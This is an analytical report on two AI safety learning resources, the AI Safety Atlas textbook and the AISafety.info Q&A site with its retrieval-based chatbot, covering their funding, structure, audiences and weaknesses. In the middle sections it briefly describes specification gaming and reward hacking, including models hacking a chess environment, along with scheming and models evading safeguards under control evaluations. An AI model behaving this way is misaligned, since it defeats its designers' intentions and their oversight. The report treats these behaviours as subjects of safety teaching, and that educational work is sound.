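# The AI Safety Atlas and AISafety.info: an online textbook and an interactive FAQ for newcomers to AI safety

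## What are these two resources, and what problem do they address?

The AI Safety Atlas is a free online textbook on AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Markov Grey is the main author, and the publisher is the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which started work in Paris in March 2024. The site has nine chapters, plus videos and guides for people who want to teach the material.

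AISafety.info, also called Stampy, is a question-and-answer site about the risk of human extinction from AI. Rob Miles, who makes educational YouTube videos about AI safety, founded it, and an international team of specialists and volunteers runs it. A visitor can browse written answers, move from one question to related ones, or ask a chatbot that searches the field's literature and replies with citations.

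The publishers differ in whether they take political positions. CeSIA's launch announcement listed policy work, technical research and public outreach alongside teaching, with a staff of eight employees, three freelancers and some volunteers. It still takes public positions. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French pledge on AI safety in November 2026, CeSIA said the pledge lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. AISafety.info, by contrast, aims to inform people about extinction risk without advocating any particular policy, and to present all the major positions where researchers disagree, according to its page *What is this site about?*

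The two resources also differ in the risks they cover. AISafety.info concentrates on future systems that act against their designers' intentions, and mostly leaves out the harm that people might do with an obedient AI. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) also covers this misuse, along with "systemic" risks, which arise when AI interacts with other complex systems such as competing companies.

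### Why the field is hard to enter

AI safety draws on machine learning, philosophy, economics and policy, and its main ideas are spread across research papers, forum posts, blogs and videos. AISafety.info's list of other introductions includes Holden Karnofsky's blog series on the "most important century", technical papers by Dan Hendrycks, Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the last with a shortened version and a presentation. Beginners can't easily tell from the titles which to start with or which assume a background in machine learning.

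Grey and his co-authors described the problem from a teacher's perspective in their first funding application on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. They wrote that a single link on a syllabus usually leads to more reading than the linked page. A blog post assumes ideas that its author picked up elsewhere, so the student follows its links to other posts, which have links of their own. Authors also use different terms for related ideas, such as "specification gaming", "reward hacking", "reward misspecification" and "proxy gaming". All of these roughly concern the gap between the goal that designers wrote down and the result they wanted, and a newcomer cannot easily tell whether a new term marks a new idea. Sometimes a philosopher and an economist have made the same point in the language of their own disciplines, and the student learns it twice without noticing.

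The team added that the confusion persists among working researchers, who waste time in discussion or miss chances to collaborate. The team members were experienced teachers, but they were also raising money for a remedy. Their point about terminology is the easiest to check, since anyone can compare a few papers. It is much harder to establish how much time the confusion wastes, and the application contains no measurement of it.

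### Research debt, interpretive labor and distillation

The Atlas team took its way of describing the problem from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay in Distill, an online journal about machine learning. The essay compares learning a subject to climbing a mountain on which every generation of researchers piles more stones. Olah and Carter think much of the climb is unnecessary, though people tend to admire it. They adapt the programming term "technical debt", which refers to the later repairs that hurriedly written code requires. Research debt is the work left to every new reader when a field's ideas are poorly explained or scattered.

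Interpretive labor is the effort of understanding an idea, which an author can take on once or leave to each reader. Research debt builds up wherever authors have left it undone. Bad writing is only one cause of this debt. Often nobody has digested the idea properly, or a few people have, but the published version is much less clear than their own understanding.

The remedy is distillation, which means rewriting existing research as a clearer explanation without adding new results. LessWrong's *Distillation and Pedagogy* defines distilling a complex subject simply as making it easier to understand. Olah and Carter set a higher standard, arguing that a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They also complain that hardly anyone distills research, because the work offers no career path and other researchers don't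 count it as a real contribution. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes the journal Distill as an attempt to keep research debt from building up in machine learning, where new methods were arriving quickly and authoritative sources were missing.

The essay also includes a simple calculation for a field in which N researchers all need to follow one another's work. Each writes one explanation, which takes effort *a* however many people read it, and must understand the other N − 1 explanations, which takes effort *b* apiece. Each person's total effort is therefore roughly *a* + *b*N, which rises as the field grows. In a group of 10, someone has to work through an explanation 90 times in total (10 people times 9 explanations). In a group of 100, the total is 9,900. At some size people give up and specialize, and the field splits into groups that no longer follow each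 other's work. Explaining more carefully raises *a* and lowers *b*, and since N multiplies *b*, this is usually worthwhile.

### The arithmetic, and what it assumes

A single text can save its readers more time than it took to write. For example, if an author spends 200 hours on an explanation that saves each reader one hour, the explanation breaks even at 200 readers, and with 1,000 readers it saves a net 800 hours. With a large audience, even tiny savings add up. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so Olah and Carter estimate that saving each reader one second saves about 30 hours in total. The Atlas team used the same reasoning in a second Manifund funding application, from 2025, which argued that one hour saved per person adds up to hundreds of hours across the field.

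This calculation holds only if people read the text. If 1,000 people open it and only 150 get far enough to save their hour, the author has spent 200 hours to save 150. Grey and his colleagues planned for impatient readers by summarizing each chapter in a page and each section in a paragraph, and putting proofs and code in appendices. The text must also save readers an hour compared with what they would have read instead, which is harder the more good introductions already exist.

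The text must also be correct, because a mistake reaches as many people as a clear sentence does. Suppose all 1,000 people read it, but one bad passage misleads 100 of them, and each later loses five hours to the misunderstanding. Together they lose 500 hours, which reduces the surplus from 800 hours to 300.

In the essay that inspired the Atlas, Olah and Carter warn that one person writing a textbook cannot clear a field's research debt, because that person's energy is "spread too thin to polish every idea from scratch." They also warn against handing distillation to people who lack expertise. These warnings raise concerns about both projects. In 2025 the Atlas had one full-time team member for nine chapters, though with co-authors and two scientific advisors. Much of the work at AISafety.info has gone to hired writers, and its *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five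 of them three months of paid work alongside Miles. This doesn't prove that either text contains serious errors, but it makes outside checking important, and both projects allow for it. The Atlas is open source, and AISafety.info's *New Distillations on Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023) asked readers to comment on any answer that seemed unclear or wrong.

The text also has to be kept current. The Atlas team put the work of upgrading one section at 20 hours or more, with three to five sections in a chapter, so a single pass through all nine chapters would take at least 540 to 900 hours. If the book saved each reader only one hour, each pass would need that many new readers to save as much time as it took. A whole textbook ought to save a serious student far more than an hour, and at ten hours each, 54 to 90 readers would be enough. But every revision takes more time, and the team acknowledged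 in 2025 that keeping up with new research had become increasingly difficult. It had begun to use AI tools to search and analyze sources.

AISafety.info has struggled to raise money. "Stampy is about to die," its team wrote in *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated fundraising appeal. Spending had fallen from about $12,000 a month to $6,000, and the appeal had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal. Written answers stay online when their editors leave, but they go out of date. Evidence on whether the Atlas is kept up to date is also thin. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry, lists the project as active and last changed in July 2026, but doesn't show when the chapters were last revised.

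### Four formats

Distillation is one way to help newcomers, and its different forms can be usefully distinguished by what the learner has to do.

Learners read a textbook in the order its author chose, with terms defined and topics connected along the way, so later chapters can build on earlier ones. An FAQ lets them look up a particular question and stop once the answer satisfies them. That suits someone with a specific doubt, but learners have to know what to ask, and nobody makes sure that the answers they read add up to a view of the field.

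A curated reading list is a set of texts and videos by different authors that a curator has chosen and put in order, usually with exercises or discussion questions. Learners still do most of the interpretation, because they have to reconcile the authors' different terms and assumptions, but they see each argument in its original form.

In a cohort course, a small group studies together on a fixed timetable and meets regularly for discussion. A facilitator, often a volunteer and not necessarily an expert, leads the meetings. The *Better Futures Fellowship*, a remote program on a related subject, has a typical format. Four to eight participants and a trained facilitator spend five weeks in discussion, at about five hours a week, and then four weeks on projects.

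Cohort courses need reading material, so they do not really compete with the other formats. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, assigns selected readings by many authors. Other courses assign a textbook. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists eight-week programs, ten-day bootcamps and a university reading group that have used the Atlas. The Center for AI Safety, an American organization, launched both a textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and an online course based on it. AISafety.info mixes formats on a single website. It lists outside introductions, and its *Intro to AI safety* offers a choice between a short overview with links to other answers and a self-contained narrative.

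The Atlas began as an adaptation of a French university course whose syllabus drew loosely on AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot's reading-list course.

### Who each resource is for

Both teams describe their readers broadly. On its donation page, Stampy's AI Safety Info promises to cater to "all audiences", including newcomers, people who want more depth, people with objections, and people who hope to get involved. Grey and colleagues address the "policymaker, researcher, engineer, or concerned citizen". Going by these descriptions, the two resources would have almost the same readers.

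In their first Manifund application, the Atlas authors wrote that AISafety.info seemed to serve lay people and potential advocates for AI safety, while they were writing for future engineers and researchers. They meant the introductory and governance chapters for general readers and the core of the book for students with technical ambitions. By 2025 they also aimed to reach policymakers and the wider public, but most of the chapters were still technical.

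| Audience | AI Safety Atlas | AISafety.info |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Welcome, mainly in the introductory and governance chapters | Main audience; asking a question requires no prior knowledge |
| Skeptics with objections | Not a named audience | Named audience |
| Students | Main audience, often through a course | Can look up single concepts |
| Future researchers and engineers | Main audience | Named audience, for people who want to join research or other projects |
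| Policymakers | Named audience, with a chapter on governance | Not a named audience |
| Course organizers | Named audience, with teaching guides and help in planning a course | Not a named audience |

Course organizers are especially important to the Atlas because each one can bring a whole class of readers. Its landing page, CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS*, displays "Facilitate" as prominently as "Learn". An early announcement by AISafety.info listed "skeptical newcomers" first among the people it hoped to reach. The announcement also mentions feedback that Stampy would not be serious enough for serious people, and the team responded by building a second, more professional-looking version of the site. *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, compiled by someone outside the project, praises the volume of material but describes the interface as "optimized for beginners", so it arranges the questions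 by topic for everyone else.

The people who distinguished between the two audiences knew both projects, because Grey had worked at AISafety.info before the Atlas. According to the second Manifund application, he wrote explanations of dozens of concepts as a distillation fellow there and helped build the chatbot. One of the site's roundups of new answers, *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), appeared on the forum LessWrong under the username markov. His interest in the problem went back to 2022, when he took part in an AI Safety Fundamentals cohort and wrote a one-page summary of every paper and post on the syllabus. Other groups shared the summaries with members who had no time to read the originals, and the Atlas team counts the summaries among the first inspirations for the textbook.

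## How is the AI Safety Atlas built, and who teaches with it?

The Atlas adapts the Turing Seminar, an accredited French university course that Charbel-Raphael Segerie, now CeSIA's executive director, taught at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay. About 100 master's students in machine learning took it in 2023. An early text, "AISF Alignment Express", was close to a reading list, with quizzes organized around outside readings. The Atlas replaced those readings with continuous explanations. Segerie and Grey wrote it with Jeanne Salle, who had also taught the seminar, and tried out drafts at ML4Good, a series of bootcamps, and in a course at AI Safety Gothenburg.

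The Atlas team had worked without funding for seven or eight months when it applied for money on Manifund, and it thought the book was about half finished. Ryan Kidd, who could award grants through the site, gave the minimum the team needed to start, and Open Philanthropy also supported the first six months. Kidd argued that student groups needed ready-made curricula and that BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety shouldn't be the only suppliers. But Kidd was slightly less confident in the book because the two didn't know each other well, Kidd and Grey, and thought the team needed editors with experience in strategy and governance. By 2025 Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, had joined as a contributing author. The two scientific advisors are Vincent Corruble, a professor at Sorbonne University, and Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic.

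### The order of the nine chapters

The original plan had ten chapters, with evaluations and governance at the end. Grey and colleagues later dropped the chapter on agent foundations, which deals with theories of decision-making and goals, and moved governance and evaluations to the middle.

The book's first chapter, on capabilities, covers why AI systems keep becoming more capable and more general, and how quickly that might continue. The second chapter covers risks, because most of them grow with capabilities. It divides them into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and systemic risks. The third chapter, on strategies, uses the same three categories, so readers can match each proposed remedy to a problem. The other six chapters build on the overview in these three.

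The fourth chapter, on governance, covers what companies and governments could control, such as chips and training data, and the rules they could adopt. The fifth, on evaluations, explains how to test whether a system is dangerous. It connects policy with technical work because a test result can trigger a rule, such as one requiring a company to improve its safeguards before continuing development.

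The remaining chapters are technical. Specification covers how to tell an AI system what people want. Generalization covers what the system learns, which can differ from the stated goal even when that goal is correct. A robot that always found the exit next to a green door in training may have learned to look for green doors. Scalable oversight covers how to supervise work that people cannot easily check. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, comes last because it might help with many of the earlier problems, including deception.

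Scheming, in which a system hides its real goals until it can act on them, comes up under risks and again under evaluations. A drawback of this chapter order is that students don't get the fuller account of how training could produce scheming until the seventh chapter. But a student who stops halfway has already read about policy, which the original plan left until the end.

The authors also point out weaknesses in the field's arguments. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, a forum version of the strategies material, cites a mathematical result on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as power. Alex Turner, its principal author, now considers the result a poor way to think about the problem.

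In September 2025 the website still had nine chapters. The team had proposed others on cooperative AI, cybersecurity and agent foundations, depending on how much money it raised. The website dated the chapter on specification to December 2023, the one on scalable oversight to July 2024 and the one on risks to November 2024, though a revised version of the risks chapter came out as a separate paper in September 2025.

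### One idea across several chapters

The risks chapter introduces specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers wrote down rather than what they wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a program that paused Tetris just before losing, so it never lost. Another program, playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners, drove in small circles to collect bonuses and outscored every human player without finishing the race. More recently, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, told to beat a chess engine, hacked the game environment when they could not win by normal play.

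The authors trace all these cases to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Their main example is a recommendation algorithm. Its designers want to show people worthwhile content, but they can't measure worth directly, so they set the algorithm to maximize time spent on the platform. The algorithm then promotes whatever keeps people scrolling, including conspiracy theories and posts that make them angry.

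The sixth chapter, Grey and Segerie's *Specification*, explains the mechanism and some possible remedies. It begins with reinforcement learning. Designers write a reward function that scores a system's behavior, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the designers can't write a good function, the system can instead learn from people. In imitation learning, it copies what people do or infers what they seem to be aiming for. In learning from human feedback, people judge its outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the predictions serve as the reward. But this learned reward is also a stand-in for what people want, and depends on their ability to judge.

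Scalable oversight addresses that dependence. People can usually say which of two short summaries is better, but comparing two enormous computer programs is much harder. Grey and Segerie discuss several proposals in *Scalable Oversight*. Supervisors could break a task into parts small enough to check. Two AI systems could argue opposite sides in front of a judge, who might notice flaws that neither system would have revealed on its own. Developers could also train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one and see whether it outperforms its supervisor. Much of this work assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

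The term "reward hacking" has different meanings in different chapters. In the 2025 risks paper, it is another name for specification gaming. In the specification chapter, it is one type of failure, alongside reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the reward mechanism itself. This is a small example of the confusing terminology that the Atlas was supposed to clear up. The risks paper is only an overview, but it is newer, so it has more recent examples, such as the chess case, than the chapter that covers the subject in depth.

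### What the website adds

Because the Atlas is online, its text can include forecasts that update automatically. These come from Metaculus, a site where people predict future events. The Atlas also has interactive charts, including one of reported AI incidents by year. Readers who hover over a technical term see a short definition from AISafety.info. The two projects have agreed that the Atlas supplies detailed content and AISafety.info supplies summaries.

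The chapters are long, and the whole book runs to more than 600 pages. *Risks*, by Grey and Segerie, has an estimated reading time of two hours for the main text alone, and includes an optional video overview. Most chapters have a facilitation guide with discussion questions. Camille Berger, who co-led the Turing Seminar while the team was writing the book, said the guide did "most of the heavy-lifting" in preparing classes. Berger also helped with several chapters, so this assessment isn't independent.

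The team first wrote in Google Docs, where reviewers could comment line by line, and exported the text to the site. It later moved to open-source editing, with software that turns the same text into web pages and printable documents. In a 2024 retrospective, organizers from 13 university groups had asked for PDFs, paper copies and discussion guides.

The AI-generated audio versions are much weaker, and the chapter pages list their known errors by timestamp. The list for scalable oversight describes one evaluation method as "extremely poorly explained" and everything near the end as "sloppy". It's good that the team publishes these lists, but a beginner listening without the page open is unlikely to notice the mistakes. The team planned to record better versions by hand if it raised enough money.

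### Using AI to review the literature

According to its second application on Manifund, the team has AI tools that analyze hundreds of sources at once, including academic papers, forum posts, podcast transcripts, think-tank reports and other courses' materials. By early 2025 the team had used these tools for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter. As evidence of improvement, the application quotes a student who liked the real-life examples and their citations.

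The evaluations chapter is the best place to judge the method because it also exists as a separate paper, *Safety by Measurement*. In it, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort tests by which of three properties they measure. Capabilities are what a model can do when testers push it to its limits, and propensities are what it tends to do by default. Control is whether safeguards still work when the model tries to get around them. Newcomers can use this scheme to see why a model that passes one kind of test might fail another.

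The paper's subtitle calls it a "systematic literature review". In such a review, authors normally explain how they searched for and chose their sources, so that someone else could repeat the process. This paper is a broad survey, but it has no methods section and its introduction doesn't describe the search, so readers can't tell what the software missed.

A large number of sources also doesn't guarantee good ones. For experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, the risks paper cites Wikipedia and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. It includes a warning that the estimates use different definitions and often lack a time frame, but a student who wanted to know what each expert said would still need to find the original statement.

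### Comparison with the Center for AI Safety's textbook

The Atlas's closest equivalent is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a textbook from the Center for AI Safety by its director, Dan Hendrycks. It is free online, has print and audiobook editions, and requires no background in AI. It opens with four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use and rogue AIs roughly match the Atlas's misuse and misalignment. The Atlas treats races and careless companies mainly as "risk amplifiers", which make other risks more likely or more severe. Hendrycks discusses specification gaming, which he calls "proxy gaming", in the material on rogue AIs.

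The books differ more in depth. According to the Atlas team, Hendrycks devotes much of his book to safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems, in which people acting in their own interest leave everyone worse off, and covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in one subsection. The Atlas has a chapter on evaluations and another on interpretability but none on monitoring, although the team's second funding application claimed that all three had their own chapters.

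The Atlas team had an interest in making its book look distinctive, but Kidd drew a similar contrast, describing Hendrycks's book as mainly an introduction to the field and the Atlas as an attempt at an in-depth overview of current technical research. Hendrycks's book is probably better for readers who want to understand why institutions fail to manage risks. The Atlas covers more of the methods relevant to people preparing for technical research. The Atlas team mentioned a possible future chapter on systems theory, which would narrow the difference.

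### Who teaches with it

All the main usage figures come from the project itself. The early 2025 funding application reported more than 400 students. CeSIA's undated *Impact* page, which has figures for the second quarter of 2025, gives higher numbers.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 400+ students | Early 2025 | Students at institutions using the Atlas, reported as six months of adoption |
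| 1,000+ students | Around mid-2025 | Students "directly reached" through universities and AI safety programs |
| About 150 students a year | Around mid-2025 | University courses and groups |
| 550+ students a year | Around mid-2025 | AI safety programs outside universities |
| 7,300 readers a year | Around mid-2025 | A projection from website analytics, including both students and independent readers |

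These figures overlap, so adding them would count many people twice. The first is also hard to interpret, because the application says the Atlas reached 400 students in six months but supports this with mostly annual figures: 250 at ML4Good, about 100 at the two ENS universities, about 80 at AI Safety Collab (an international program of local courses) and 30 to 50 at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver.

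CeSIA created the ML4Good bootcamps, and Segerie and Salle had taught the ENS course. Those two programs account for about three-quarters of the students in the application's breakdown (350 of roughly 470). The application's claim that adoption is "largely organic", with organizers discovering the book and choosing it on its merits, is therefore only partly true.

Other groups chose the book independently. Organizers in Germany and Russia used early drafts without the authors' knowledge, and a facilitator in Moscow later wrote to thank them. UBC's group and AI Safety Collab both used the Atlas again after trying it once. This is better evidence than a testimonial because the organizers had seen how it worked with their own students. CeSIA says AI Safety Collab had more than 300 students in the second quarter of 2025. Its course directory lists a record cohort of 236, with separate entries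 for several local groups in the same program.

The ENS course using the Atlas has seven two-hour sessions and a project, while UBC has run a seven-week reading group with it. ML4Good has used the Atlas in Europe, Asia, Canada and Latin America, including at a bootcamp on governance.

The Atlas's contributors also have some connection to international policy work. Corruble, the Atlas advisor, co-wrote *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) with support from Segerie for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. The report states that it doesn't represent the position of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's AI website hosts *AI safety solutions risk mapping*, an article about GRASP, a catalog of safety measures for policymakers. GRASP's developers presented it at the Paris AI summit in February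 2025 and planned to update it continuously. This work suggests that the Atlas's contributors have relevant expertise, but it isn't evidence that policymakers read the Atlas.

### What the ratings measure

Students rate chapters on writing, their understanding and other qualities. In early 2025, newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7. The target was 4.5 for understanding and for willingness to recommend the book. The team attributed the difference to its growing experience and better methods. That may be right, but the chapters cover different subjects, and students might rate a chapter on reinforcement learning lower than an equally well-written one on risks. The application doesn't include the number of students who gave ratings.

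Students' ratings of their own understanding don't measure how much they learned. A fluent explanation can leave someone confident about an idea they couldn't apply to a new example, and people who gave up on a chapter may never have rated it. To measure learning, the team would have to test students before and after reading, preferably alongside a similar group that read something else. An Atlas certificate usually requires attending at least 80% of sessions, reading the book, joining discussions and submitting a project. A good project may show that a student understands the material, but some of that understanding could have come from outside the book.

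### Criticisms and the authors' responses

The most specific criticism came from Alejandro Acelas, who planned to use material from the risks chapter at a machine learning bootcamp. Acelas found a talk based on the chapter clear and worth showing, but said it left out important caveats from two biosecurity studies. In one, chatbots helped students with a dangerous task, but the plans contained critical errors. In the other, the students had advice from a leading expert. Without those details, both results sound more alarming than they were. Acelas also didn't want the talk to be participants' only perspective on the future of AI.

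The 2025 version of the chapter is more careful. Grey and Segerie say in a footnote that the students had previously heard from experts and that anyone using the information would still need laboratory skills. They add in the main text that, as of late 2024, a US commission had found no meaningful increase in risk over what people could already find online. They still don't mention the errors in the chatbots' plans. They thank Acelas in the acknowledgements but don't say whether Acelas's comments led to the changes. Their conclusion also discusses AI's possible benefits, but only briefly, after a long account of the dangers.

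Staffing is a more persistent problem. Grey, the only full-time team member, handled research, writing, the website and videos, and each video took about 40 hours. In early 2025 the team asked for €47,000 to keep going for six months and update four chapters, or €94,000 to update all nine over a year. Larger budgets of €134,000 and €183,000 would have paid for contractors, translations and facilitators. The team acknowledged in its application that doing all of this at once could make everything mediocre.

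It also called going out of date "a big risk". The team mainly planned to address this by automating more of the literature review. If that didn't work well enough, the team would either cover fewer topics or raise money for more researchers and editors.

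## How does AISafety.info answer a newcomer's question?

Unlike the Atlas, which grew out of a university course, AISafety.info grew out of Rob Miles's Discord server, where volunteers spent about three years building it in their free time. They collected questions partly through monthly forum threads, where people could ask things they worried would sound dumb. The April 2023 slides *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* list a Discord bot, a website of curated answers and a search tool as parts of one effort.

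Writers for AISafety.info began receiving pay in 2023, when the first distillation fellowship offered $2,500 a month, funded by a group called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. According to AISafety.info, applicants first had to write or improve answers on the site, and the team judged applicants' feedback to other writers partly by the "stamps" those writers gave them. A second fellowship ran from July 3 to October 2 at the same rate. *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* describes a three-day writing event in June, with prizes of up to $1,000, as the main way to choose the fellows.

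Trial work of this kind is a good test of whether someone can write a clear answer and take edits, but it's less likely to reveal whether they would notice a subtle technical mistake. To catch those mistakes, the team relied on Miles, who was in charge of quality control, and at launch it asked specialists to advise on the answers in their own areas.

The site soft-launched on October 5, 2023, to gather feedback before Miles promoted it on YouTube. It had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding application from about the same time, gives the number as about 300, a difference probably due more to rounding than growth. The homepage gave no count in March 2026, but work on the answers has continued. Alignment Research Feed, which lists new writing in the field, includes an AISafety.info article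 dated February 26, 2026, on representation theorems, a topic in decision theory that few newcomers are likely to ask about.

According to the application, the team had received about $100,000 from two funders, all of it for writing fellowships, and had an offer of $75,000 for another fellowship. A larger request to fund software developers had failed, so volunteers built the interface, which was the subject of many of the early complaints.

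### Branching questions

When a visitor arrived, AISafety.info showed a few example questions and hid the rest. Clicking on a question opened its answer and added related questions to the page. The team was trying to avoid a problem with conventional FAQs, which are either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. Visitors with a particular question could search for it, or ask the editors to write an answer if none existed.

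This lets people pursue their own doubts. A reader who learns that an AI system might resist being switched off can go straight to why anyone would build such a system, without first reading a chapter on something else. But readers also have to keep track of how they reached each question. One early visitor complained that closing an answer left all its follow-up questions open, so the page became more cluttered with every click, and that it was impossible to tell which question had led to which. The team agreed that this was confusing and said it already planned to change it.

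Another reader got stuck on the first sentence of the introduction, which says that AI systems are growing "increasingly capable". The reader asked what kind of systems it meant and what they were capable of. The team replied that a site for all audiences has to balance gaps in the explanation against length, and that this passage had room for some more text and links.

The same reader disliked the glossary, a feature markov announced in May 2023 that gives technical terms pop-up definitions. The Atlas uses the same definitions. Every use of a term was underlined, even when a single paragraph mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI) several times. The team passed along the suggestion to mark only the first use, but pointed out that someone who started reading halfway down might then meet an unexplained term.

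### Two guided introductions

The team later wrote two introductions for people who don't arrive with a question. *Community Feedback Request*, which asked forum readers to criticize both, describes the intended reader as a reasonably smart member of the public. The short introduction is a single article that takes about 16 minutes to read and should give a decent picture to someone who reads nothing else. The longer one has 14 articles of three to five minutes each, or roughly 40 to 70 minutes in total.

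The longer introduction has four parts. The first argues that AI systems far smarter than people may arrive soon, and the second argues that their goals may conflict with ours. The third covers the consequences, including extinction and the benefits of safe AI. The fourth argues that humanity has no real plan. Each article also has to make sense alone, because the team wanted readers to be able to link to it without the rest.

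A commenter pointed out that people's objections vary widely. An article that answers all of them is too long to finish, and one that skips a reader's favorite objection won't persuade that reader. The commenter suggested collapsible sections, so that readers could see from the titles that an answer exists without opening it. The team agreed that the balance was difficult and asked whether links to other pages would work as well, but the commenter thought links interrupted the reading more. Branching questions had mostly solved the old FAQ problem of serving readers with different objections, but it came back once the team wanted everyone to read the same article.

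### Opening with extinction

By 2026 the homepage no longer started with questions. A March 20 copy of it in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* opens with two headlines, "Smarter-than-human AI may come soon" and "It could lead to human extinction." Two buttons, "Wait, AI will do what?" and "I need more arguments", appear below them with links to four supporting claims: that AI is advancing fast, may pursue goals, can win a conflict against us, and worries experts. An invitation to help comes next, followed by the chatbot.

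This opening has the advantage of being honest about what the site is for. A visitor who read several mild pages about software errors before reaching one about human extinction might reasonably feel tricked. The headlines also address a danger the team described in its funding application, that the site might convince people AI will be very powerful without convincing them it is hard to align. Someone who came away with that view might want to build it first.

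All four links support the headline, and none leads to the case against it. Skeptics may therefore see a campaign and stop reading, or read only to find mistakes. The developer of a rival chatbot presented it in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a forum post from October 2025. One visitor felt that the site wanted to convince people, and so became guarded before the conversation started. That is one person's reaction to a different site, but AISafety.info's homepage could easily provoke it too.

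The tone of the short introduction may not help. *A case for AI safety*, an early version, compares society to a frog in slowly heating water and tells readers to "Read that again" after a prediction about AGI. It says of a conflict with a superintelligent AI that "the exact path to defeat matters less than its inevitability." It gives dissenting experts two sentences, one saying that they exist and one summarizing their views, then says it is no longer reasonable to dismiss extinction risk as a fringe concern. The team wanted the introductions to be both frank about its beliefs and non-combative, and this version does better on frankness. It also fits poorly with the site's policy of presenting all the major positions, which the reference answers follow more closely.

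The team planned to compare different presentations by showing them to different visitors, but no results appear to be public. Without them, it is unclear how many skeptics leave because of the headline and how many people stay because of it.

### How the chatbot writes an answer

Editors can write answers to common questions, and the chatbot is supposed to handle the uncommon ones, which are far too numerous for editors to cover. Early encouragement included a $5,000 bounty from a forum user, ArthurB, for a conversational program that would take people quickly through the usual bad arguments about alignment.

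The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages in a document collection and a language model writes an answer from them. One sample question on the homepage is "What is the orthogonality thesis?" AISafety.info's article of the same title defines the thesis as the view that intelligence and values can vary independently, so even a very intelligent system could have any terminal goals (goals it pursues for their own sake). For example, a brilliant AI could in principle care only about collecting stamps, and Stampy's name is a joke about this idea.

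Software first gathers documents into the Alignment Research Dataset, long before anyone asks a question. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* explains that the dataset began at the sixth AI Safety Camp, a research program. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* lists 14,271 entries, including papers, forum posts, newsletters, videos and AISafety.info's own answers. For a question about the orthogonality thesis, useful sources would probably include selected LessWrong posts and the blog of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed a strong version of the thesis.

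The software then cuts each document into passages of a fixed size and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar ideas get similar lists. When the question arrives, the software converts it the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest, so a visitor doesn't need the right vocabulary. "Would a smarter AI automatically be kinder?" shares hardly any words with the name of the thesis, but it should lead to many of the same passages.

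Next, the program puts the retrieved passages into a prompt, along with the question and instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources. The language model writes a summary from these, and the site displays the summary with links to the sources. The early prototype also offered three levels of difficulty, which used the same passages and differed only in the instructions.

### What citations can and can't do

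The homepage warns visitors that Stampy can be inaccurate and that they should always verify its sources. Citations make this much easier, because a reader can check the cited page instead of searching the literature. But the model writes each sentence itself, and nothing in the process guarantees that the cited source supports it.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim only that a superintelligent AI with bad goals is possible, not that one is likely. People have sometimes taken it to mean that a real AI project is equally likely to produce any set of goals, a misreading that the site's human-written answer corrects in a footnote. If the dataset contains a similar article, cutting it into fixed-size passages could separate the footnote from the main claim, so that the program retrieves the claim alone. The model might then repeat the misreading and cite an article that includes an explicit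 correction. A newcomer who checked that the link was real but didn't read the article to the end would miss the mistake.

Checking a citation also doesn't reveal what the program failed to retrieve. The human-written answer describes several criticisms of the thesis. Some moral realists, for example, think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover objective moral truths and follow them, and Nora Belrose argues that the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on the interpretation. A generated answer could leave out every critic while citing each of its sentences correctly. The collection may also bias the answers. StampyAI warns developers who train models on it that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. The warning is about training, but the chatbot retrieves passages from the same posts.

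### Human-written answers first

The early prototype always generated its first answer, even when an editor had already written a good one. Human-written material appeared afterwards as suggested follow-up questions, with a darker background to distinguish it. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, Stampy now gives a human-written answer when one exists and generates one only when it finds no match.

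The switch didn't work smoothly at first. In *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a team member reviewed the available screen recordings of chatbot sessions from June to early August 2024. One visitor typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and got a generated answer, although the site had a human-written one. Clicking a suggested question brought up the human-written answer, but typing the same words did not. The reviewer proposed matching questions by meaning. By October 2025, the developer of the rival chatbot described Stampy as "pretty good at returning human-written answers", which suggests the team had largely fixed the problem.

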